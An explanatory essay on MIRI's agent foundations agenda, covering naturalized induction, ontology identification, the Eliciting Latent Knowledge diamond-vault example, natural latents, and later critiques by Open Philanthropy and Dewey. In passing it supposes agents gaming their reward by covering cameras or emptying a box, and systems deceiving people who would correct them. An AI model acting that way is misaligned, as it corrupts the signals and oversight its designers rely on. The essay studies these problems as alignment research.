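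This argument assumes that the agent is capable enough to find such a plan and that its world contains one. A chess program rewarded for winning, for example, has no camera to cover. But the Legg–Hutter measure is supposed to rank agents of unlimited ability, so the assumption is fair for Soares's purpose.

An agent learns only from its observations, but it can use them to build a model of the world and choose between plans by what happens in the model. An agent that wants people to be happy can predict that the photograph will produce a video of smiles without making anyone happier, so it has no reason to use the photograph. One could instead build this inference into the reward rule, which would estimate from the video whether the people are real. As a commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* pointed out, a rule that uses only sensory data must either be wrong or have a second induction system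 hidden inside it. In both designs, some part of the system has to find the people in a model of the world.

### Finding diamonds in a model of the world

Soares calls this problem ontology identification. An ontology here is the set of things a model or goal is stated in terms of, such as atoms, people or money. To avoid arguments about what happiness is, he uses the objective-sounding goal of making as much diamond as possible. An agent's score is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms, integrated over time. A one-carat diamond has about 10^22 carbon atoms, nearly all bonded this way, so keeping one for a year adds about 10^22 atom-years to the score.

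The definition is imperfect even as chemistry, because the central atom of neopentane, a gas, is also bonded to four other carbon atoms. This mistake is in the goal itself, so a perfect method of ontology identification would preserve it.

Soares was interested in the next difficulty, which is finding the diamonds in the agent's world-model. In Hutter's setting, a history of the world is a Turing machine and a record of the agent's actions and observations, and nothing on the machine's tape is labelled "carbon". One program might keep a list of atoms and their positions. Another might store the density of matter at each point in space, and a third might compute only what the camera will record and never represent the inside of a closed box. All three could predict the same video, but we would need a different method to count diamonds in each, and in the third there may be nothing to count.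 In MIRI's technical agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) therefore also ask which types of world-model allow ontology identification at all.

Quantum physics makes scoring harder, because the real world doesn't quite match the terms of the goal. In a quantum model, the electrons in a bond don't belong to particular atoms, and the state of the world can be a superposition of arrangements with different numbers of bonds. Soares expects an accurate model to still have something that corresponds to atoms, just as a model made of atoms has something that corresponds to water. But the match may be "convoluted and full of edge cases", and an agent maximizing its score has a reason to seek them out.

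An agent may also replace its theory of physics with another. A goal stated in terms of the old theory may then have no meaning in the new one, a problem Peter de Blanc called an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). De Blanc represented the two theories as small finite-state machines. He looked for a mapping between their states that made the effects of the agent's actions as similar as possible under both theories, and used it to translate the old goal. This works best when the new theory is a more detailed version of the old one. If the agent discovers that what it called carbon is two substances that behave differently, the mapping may not settle whether both should count as carbon. Soares describes de Blanc's work as a preliminary examination of the problem.

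### Two separate problems

Naturalized induction is the problem of deciding which worlds an embedded agent should consider and how it should learn which one it is in. Ontology identification is the problem of judging how well any one of those worlds satisfies a goal. Soares and Fallenstein list them as separate technical problems, and solving one would not solve the other.

An agent with a perfect solution to naturalized induction could know the exact laws of physics and its own place in the world, and still be unable to tell which parts of its model are diamonds. A perfect diamond counter would give the number of diamonds in every possible world, but it wouldn't determine which worlds are likely or which contain the agent. Even AIXI, which is outside its world, would face the problem of ontology identification if we wanted it to make diamonds.

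The two problems overlap. An agent, like a diamond, is a large-scale thing that we have to find in a low-level description, so a general method for finding such things might help define what it means for a world to embed an agent. It might also give us a better way to score predictions. We could ask the robot about the weather or the contents of a locked box and check its answers against the actual state of the world, instead of grading it on its camera's input, which it can control by taping over the lens. But the robot could still cheat by emptying the box to make its contents easier to predict.

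### Later work on ontology identification

In December 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center published *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They replaced the arbitrary Turing machine with a trained neural network, and the complete goal with questions that people already understand. In their main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and a network predicts what the cameras will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the network correctly predicts that the video will show a diamond. The network's internal state may still contain the information that the diamond is gone.

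The aim is to train a "reporter" that uses this internal state to answer the question "is the diamond still there?" People can provide correct training answers only for cases they understand. On those cases, a reporter that gives the answer a person would believe after watching the video does as well as one that translates the network's internal state. Their answers differ only when the video misleads people, which is when a correct answer matters most. Christiano and colleagues proposed a series of training methods and found a possible way for each to fail. The Center paid out $274,000 in prizes for further ideas in 2022, but nobody produced a complete solution. Later that year, its researchers began trying to explain why the network normally predicts a diamond, so that they could raise an alarm if it made the same prediction for a different reason. This approach could catch the thief without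 translating the network's entire internal state, but the researchers first had to develop a mathematical theory of explanation.

John Wentworth and David Lorell have worked on the mathematics of when translation is possible. They study natural latents, which are hidden variables that meet two conditions. Once we know the variable, learning about one part of a system doesn't help us predict the others, and we can work out the variable from any one part. The bias of a coin is approximately a natural latent for two batches of 1,000 flips. If we know that the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the first batch doesn't help us predict the second, and we can estimate the bias to within about three percentage points from either batch alone. The spacing and orientation of the atoms in a diamond are plausibly another example, since any small piece has the same pattern as the whole crystal.

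In *Natural Latents: Latent Variables Stable Across Ontologies* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell considered two agents that make the same predictions using different hidden variables. They proved that if one agent's variable is a natural latent, the other agent can recover it from any variable of its own that makes the parts independent. Given the second agent's variable, the parts are independent, but we can still read the natural latent off either part, and the two readings always agree. Independent quantities can always agree only if they are fixed, so the second agent's variable must determine the natural latent. The result holds approximately when the conditions do.

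This goes further than de Blanc's work because it specifies when a translation must exist. But it assumes that the two agents make the same predictions about the same observable parts, and an agent that discovers quantum mechanics will start to predict some things differently. It also takes the division into parts as given. *Research Agenda*, a 2025 plan for building a world-model that people can read, considers the theory of such abstractions well developed but points out that the same object can move from one set of low-level variables to another. A glider in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules, travels across the grid and is soon made of entirely different cells. Similarly, in any model that divides space into fixed regions, a diamond moved by a robot's hand passes from one region's variables to another's. To learn what a diamond is, a program needs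 many examples of the same structure, but to recognize those examples in raw data it already has to know roughly what a diamond is. The plan has only preliminary ideas for avoiding this circularity.

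## What a formal statement of the problem was meant to do for alignment

Soares and Fallenstein wanted formal statements of naturalized induction and ontology identification because they thought these would help people build smarter-than-human AI safely. They call such a system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, and they didn't expect systems to be aligned by default. More resources make nearly any goal easier to reach, so a system with an arbitrary goal would have reason to take resources that people are using and to deceive anyone who might try to correct it.

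### Where the two problems fit in the agenda

The agenda divides alignment into three challenges. Value specification means giving the system goals worth pursuing. Error tolerance means building it so that its designers can still correct their mistakes. "Highly reliable agent designs" are designs that would reliably pursue whatever goals they were given, and the agenda lists four topics under this heading:

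- **Realistic world-models:** how an agent can learn about a world that contains it and achieve goals there. Naturalized induction and ontology identification are the two technical problems in this topic.
- **Decision theory:** what makes one available action better than another.
- **Logical uncertainty:** how to reason well about consequences that one can't compute.
- **Vingean reflection:** how an agent can justifiably trust a successor that is smarter than itself, and whose actions it therefore can't predict in detail.

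The topics depend on each other. Soares had said that an agent would need to handle logical uncertainty to solve naturalized induction. In the agenda, he and Fallenstein say that a theory of logical uncertainty seems necessary even to state the problem. This is less obvious, since Solomonoff's score applies to any predictor, however it makes its predictions.

Ontology identification matters for value learning, in which a system learns from examples what people want. If people label states of the system's world-model as good or bad, the labels may become meaningless when the system adopts a better model. If they label observations instead, such as videos of happy people, the system has to work out which things in the world the labels refer to. It may settle on anything human-shaped that looks happy, and start building animatronic puppets. The system could also learn by modelling the people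 who give it instructions. Soares and Fallenstein want such a model to represent a person as part of the larger world, so the problem of locating an agent within a world also applies to people.

### The argument from confidence to formalization

The case for formalizing these problems has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Testing can't justify enough confidence in a smarter-than-human system.
2. Enough confidence requires knowing exactly what problem the system is supposed to solve, and why it should be expected to solve it.
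3. The problem a real system faces is an embedded one, because the world contains and computes the system.
4. Designers therefore need a formal statement of the embedded problem.

The first premise rests on the difference between a test and the real world. An evolutionary search once turned a circuit board into a radio. It would never have found that solution on a simulated board that included only the features that seemed relevant. A smarter-than-human system could find strategies its programmers never imagined, and one mistake might be catastrophic.

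The second premise contains two tasks. Researchers could start defining the problem in 2014, but nobody could explain why a practical system should work until there was one to examine. The third premise is the subject of Soares's report. A proof that a program scores nearly as well as possible on the Legg–Hutter measure would only cover worlds that can't damage the program or make it overheat, and the reward from a photograph of smiling people would count as a success.

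It is less clear how exact the definition has to be. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in the original version of the agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), that in safety-critical applications it is crucial that "the theory come first". The later version calls only for "certain theoretical insights". In 2017, Soares conceded further that the code of a general AI wouldn't have to be free of bugs or proven safe to be worth running. He thought that a serious flaw would most likely stop the system from working at all or make it misaligned in some obvious way.

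He was more worried about early design decisions that seem minor. In the early 1970s, the designers of the C programming language marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, which still causes security vulnerabilities. On this view, a theory of embedded agents is valuable because it helps designers avoid such choices. This is a weaker claim than that nobody can justify confidence without such a theory.

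### From Poe to Shannon

Soares and Fallenstein explain what they want from a theory by comparing it with the history of computer chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. Poe knew of Charles Babbage's calculating machine but argued that no mere machine could play chess. He reasoned that gears can carry out a calculation because each step follows necessarily from the last, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the position, and the opponent is free to choose too.

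In 1950, Claude Shannon described how a machine could, in principle, play chess perfectly. It lists every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on to the end of the game. It then works backwards through this tree of possible games, assuming that each player chooses the best available move. Suppose that one move allows replies that leave us 3 points ahead or 5 points behind, while another allows replies that leave us 1 point ahead or level. The opponent would answer the first move by putting us 5 points behind and the second by leaving us level, so the second move is better. The position doesn't have to determine either player's move.

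No computer can build the full game tree of chess, so a practical program looks a few moves ahead and estimates the value of the positions it reaches, for instance by counting pieces. The full tree defines what those estimates should approximate. Soares and Fallenstein think it would be hard to justify confidence in a chess heuristic without the idea of the full tree, and they want the same kind of foundation for general intelligence.

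The comparison with chess before Shannon probably understates how much alignment is missing, because chess players already agreed on the rules and on what counts as checkmate. Naturalized induction involves working out which worlds are possible for an embedded agent, which is more like working out the rules. If the goal is to make diamonds, defining what counts as winning requires ontology identification.

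### What a solution would provide

Soares expected a solution to provide new concepts as well as a score for embedded agents. Solomonoff's problem had led to an ideal method of prediction and to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. Soares hoped that an embedded version of the problem would show what kind of prior an ideal embedded reasoner should use. Designers could then judge a practical method by how closely it approximates the ideal, as they can judge a chess heuristic by comparing it with the full game tree.

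Soares didn't expect to get a program that anyone could run. Even good answers to his questions would be "impractical at best and almost certainly uncomputable".

### Why these problems, and why so early

Soares and Fallenstein had four criteria for choosing problems, and the fourth shows that they expected AI to do much of the later work:

- **Tractable:** researchers can make progress now, without a design for a smarter-than-human system.
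- **Uncrowded:** few people are working on the problem, and ordinary AI research may not solve it. The agenda leaves out program verification, which is crucial for reliable software, because many researchers already study it.
- **Focused:** a solution would help with building aligned systems in particular, and not just more intelligent ones.
- **Hard to delegate:** people can't safely leave the problem to machines.

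A capable AI would have its own reasons to improve its vision or its understanding of language, so people can more safely leave those tasks to it. But an AI with an incentive to deceive its programmers can't be trusted to design a system without that incentive. Delegation is also risky when people don't know exactly what they are asking for. For example, probability theory lets us ask a machine for better approximations to ideal Bayesian reasoning. If we didn't have the theory, we could only ask for good ways to revise our confidence in claims, and we'd have trouble judging the answer.

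Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that work on a better theory of induction or decision-making may not seem to meet the "focused" criterion, because it sounds like general AI research and might help people build powerful systems sooner. They argue that it would help even more with alignment. Crude methods may be enough to build a smarter-than-human system that works for reasons nobody understands, but aligning one requires knowing what the methods are supposed to approximate.

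This reply depends on the argument from confidence. If designers can align a system without the theory, there is no special reason to think the theory would help alignment more than capability. More recent experience also suggests that alignment and capability research are hard to separate. *What just happened?*, a 2026 post about the field's history, argues that alignment researchers played a major role in advancing AI capabilities, and that the distinction has lost most of its meaning.

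Soares and Fallenstein also considered that their work might turn out to be irrelevant. They saw this as a risk of any research done in advance, and thought it would be worse to need a mature theory in a few decades and not have one.

### Outside criticism

In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (2022), Rice and Manheim call such designs one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety. The most thorough outside review came in 2016 from Open Philanthropy, which was deciding how large a grant to give MIRI. MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics took part, and Daniel Dewey, a program officer, spent about 100 hours studying the agenda.

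Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress, comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It also thought, more tentatively, that the agenda had limited potential to reduce risk compared with other research. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 and decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. MIRI (2016) reported that the $500,000 was the largest grant it had received. Open Philanthropy (2017) then gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years.

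Four of the five results were about logical uncertainty and one was about systems that reason about themselves; Soares's report was not among them. The published reviews, Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), cover three of the papers. They are therefore evidence about the quality of MIRI's research and the value of its general approach, but don't assess the formulation of naturalized induction.

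One of the anonymous advisers challenged the second premise of the argument from confidence. The adviser expected that people would probably have to build systems trained to reason well, and that the systems' reliability would be "ultimately an empirical question".

Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, agreed that designers would probably not have a principled understanding of early smarter-than-human systems. He guessed that the real disagreement was about how hard it would be to align those systems without such an understanding. He also thought basic research could change which kind of AI gets built first more easily than the advisers believed. One reviewer expected future AI to rely on heuristics, and Soares replied that a heuristic probably won't work well if it approximates something that wouldn't work.

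### Dewey's estimate

In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, Daniel Dewey (2017) agreed that AIXI and Solomonoff induction are unsatisfying descriptions of how an AI should reason, mostly for the reasons MIRI gave. But he gave a mature version of MIRI's theory about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI, assuming that they did little other alignment research. Taking other research into account, he lowered this to about 10%.

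Dewey couldn't find a case of anyone using a complete formal description of ideal reasoning to fix or prevent a problem in a real AI system. AIXI was the obvious candidate, but he had heard only that two accomplished machine learning researchers found it inspiring. A neural network that predicts its next input might technically approximate Solomonoff induction, but that description might not help anyone understand how the network fails. He also noted that few AI researchers supported the work, although the field had taken up other parts of MIRI's agenda.

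He saw more promise in training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. The system wouldn't need a perfect model of what people want, since even a vague one is enough to show that they don't want to be killed. If the lack of a theory caused serious problems, he thought some would probably show up in earlier, less dangerous systems. Despite his low estimate, he wanted MIRI to continue at about its current size, because few others were likely to do the work.

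Soares replied in the comments that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas that AI researchers were already using. He thought the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes offered better examples of useful theory. Bayesian ideas help researchers analyse machine learning methods, and he hoped a theory of logical uncertainty would help similarly. Another commenter suggested a more modest precedent in temporal logic, which programmers use to specify how several processes should share data, for example by requiring that every process waiting for a resource eventually gets it. The logic doesn't describe the whole program, but it helps them prevent a class of errors that are easy to make. A theory of embedded agents could be useful in this way without completely describing any real AI.

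In the same discussion, Paul Christiano, whose ideas had influenced Dewey, argued that Solomonoff induction has reliability problems much like those of machine learning. He saw this as a reason to work on the problems common to both before working on embedded agents or ontology identification.

### MIRI's later course

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant reorganized the agenda around the ways being part of the world makes an agent's task harder. The chapter on learning, MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, groups naturalized induction with problems such as realizability, logical uncertainty and ontological crises. It describes an agent with separate parts for knowledge of itself, hypotheses about the universe and a bridge between them, much as Bensinger had proposed. But it questions whether this structure is right, since babies don't seem to learn this way.

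The chapter defends the research as a way to understand a phenomenon. In one example, a programmer complains that a theorist's model would take too long to run, and the theorist answers that nobody is meant to run it. The model is useful if it explains something that is also true of programs people can run. But Demski and Garrabrant add that an idealization can leave out too much. We may learn something from AIXI about agents that approximate Bayesian reasoning, but embedded agents also have to solve problems that AIXI never faces.

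MIRI has since moved away from this work. In the *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, ranked policy and communications above research and said MIRI had become more pessimistic about technical alignment work succeeding in time unless governments slowed AI development. Its agent foundations researchers left that year. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares compare current alignment research to alchemy and call for an international halt to superintelligent AI development. Soares still thinks people need to understand such systems much better before building them, but he no longer expects researchers to gain that understanding in time without a halt.

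### The premises in 2026

Developers have built highly capable AI by training large neural networks, without a theory of naturalized induction. Soares and Fallenstein had thought this was possible, so it doesn't refute their argument. But it makes the advisers' doubts about deep learning more relevant, because someone would now have to connect the theory to neural networks designed without it.

The evidence on whether these systems can be aligned without the theory is mixed. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models are also better aligned by several measures, including how well they comply with their specifications, but that alignment hasn't improved enough to match the higher stakes. Developers also haven't fully solved problems such as adversarial robustness, a model's ability to keep behaving well when someone tries to make it misbehave.

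The improvements came without a formal statement of the embedded problem, which gives some support to Dewey's view that other alignment research could make up for the lack of one. But the first premise is about systems much smarter than the people testing them, and measurements of existing models don't settle whether it is true.

Developers have also begun to use AI to speed up AI development, according to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*. Soares and Fallenstein had expected machines to take over this kind of work, but they worried about delegating the agenda's own problems. Success with ordinary AI development doesn't show that delegating those problems would be safe.

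If people give an AI a precise definition of what it means for a world to embed an agent, they can check its proofs about that definition. It is harder to check that the definition matches what they meant, and a valid proof can't show that it does.
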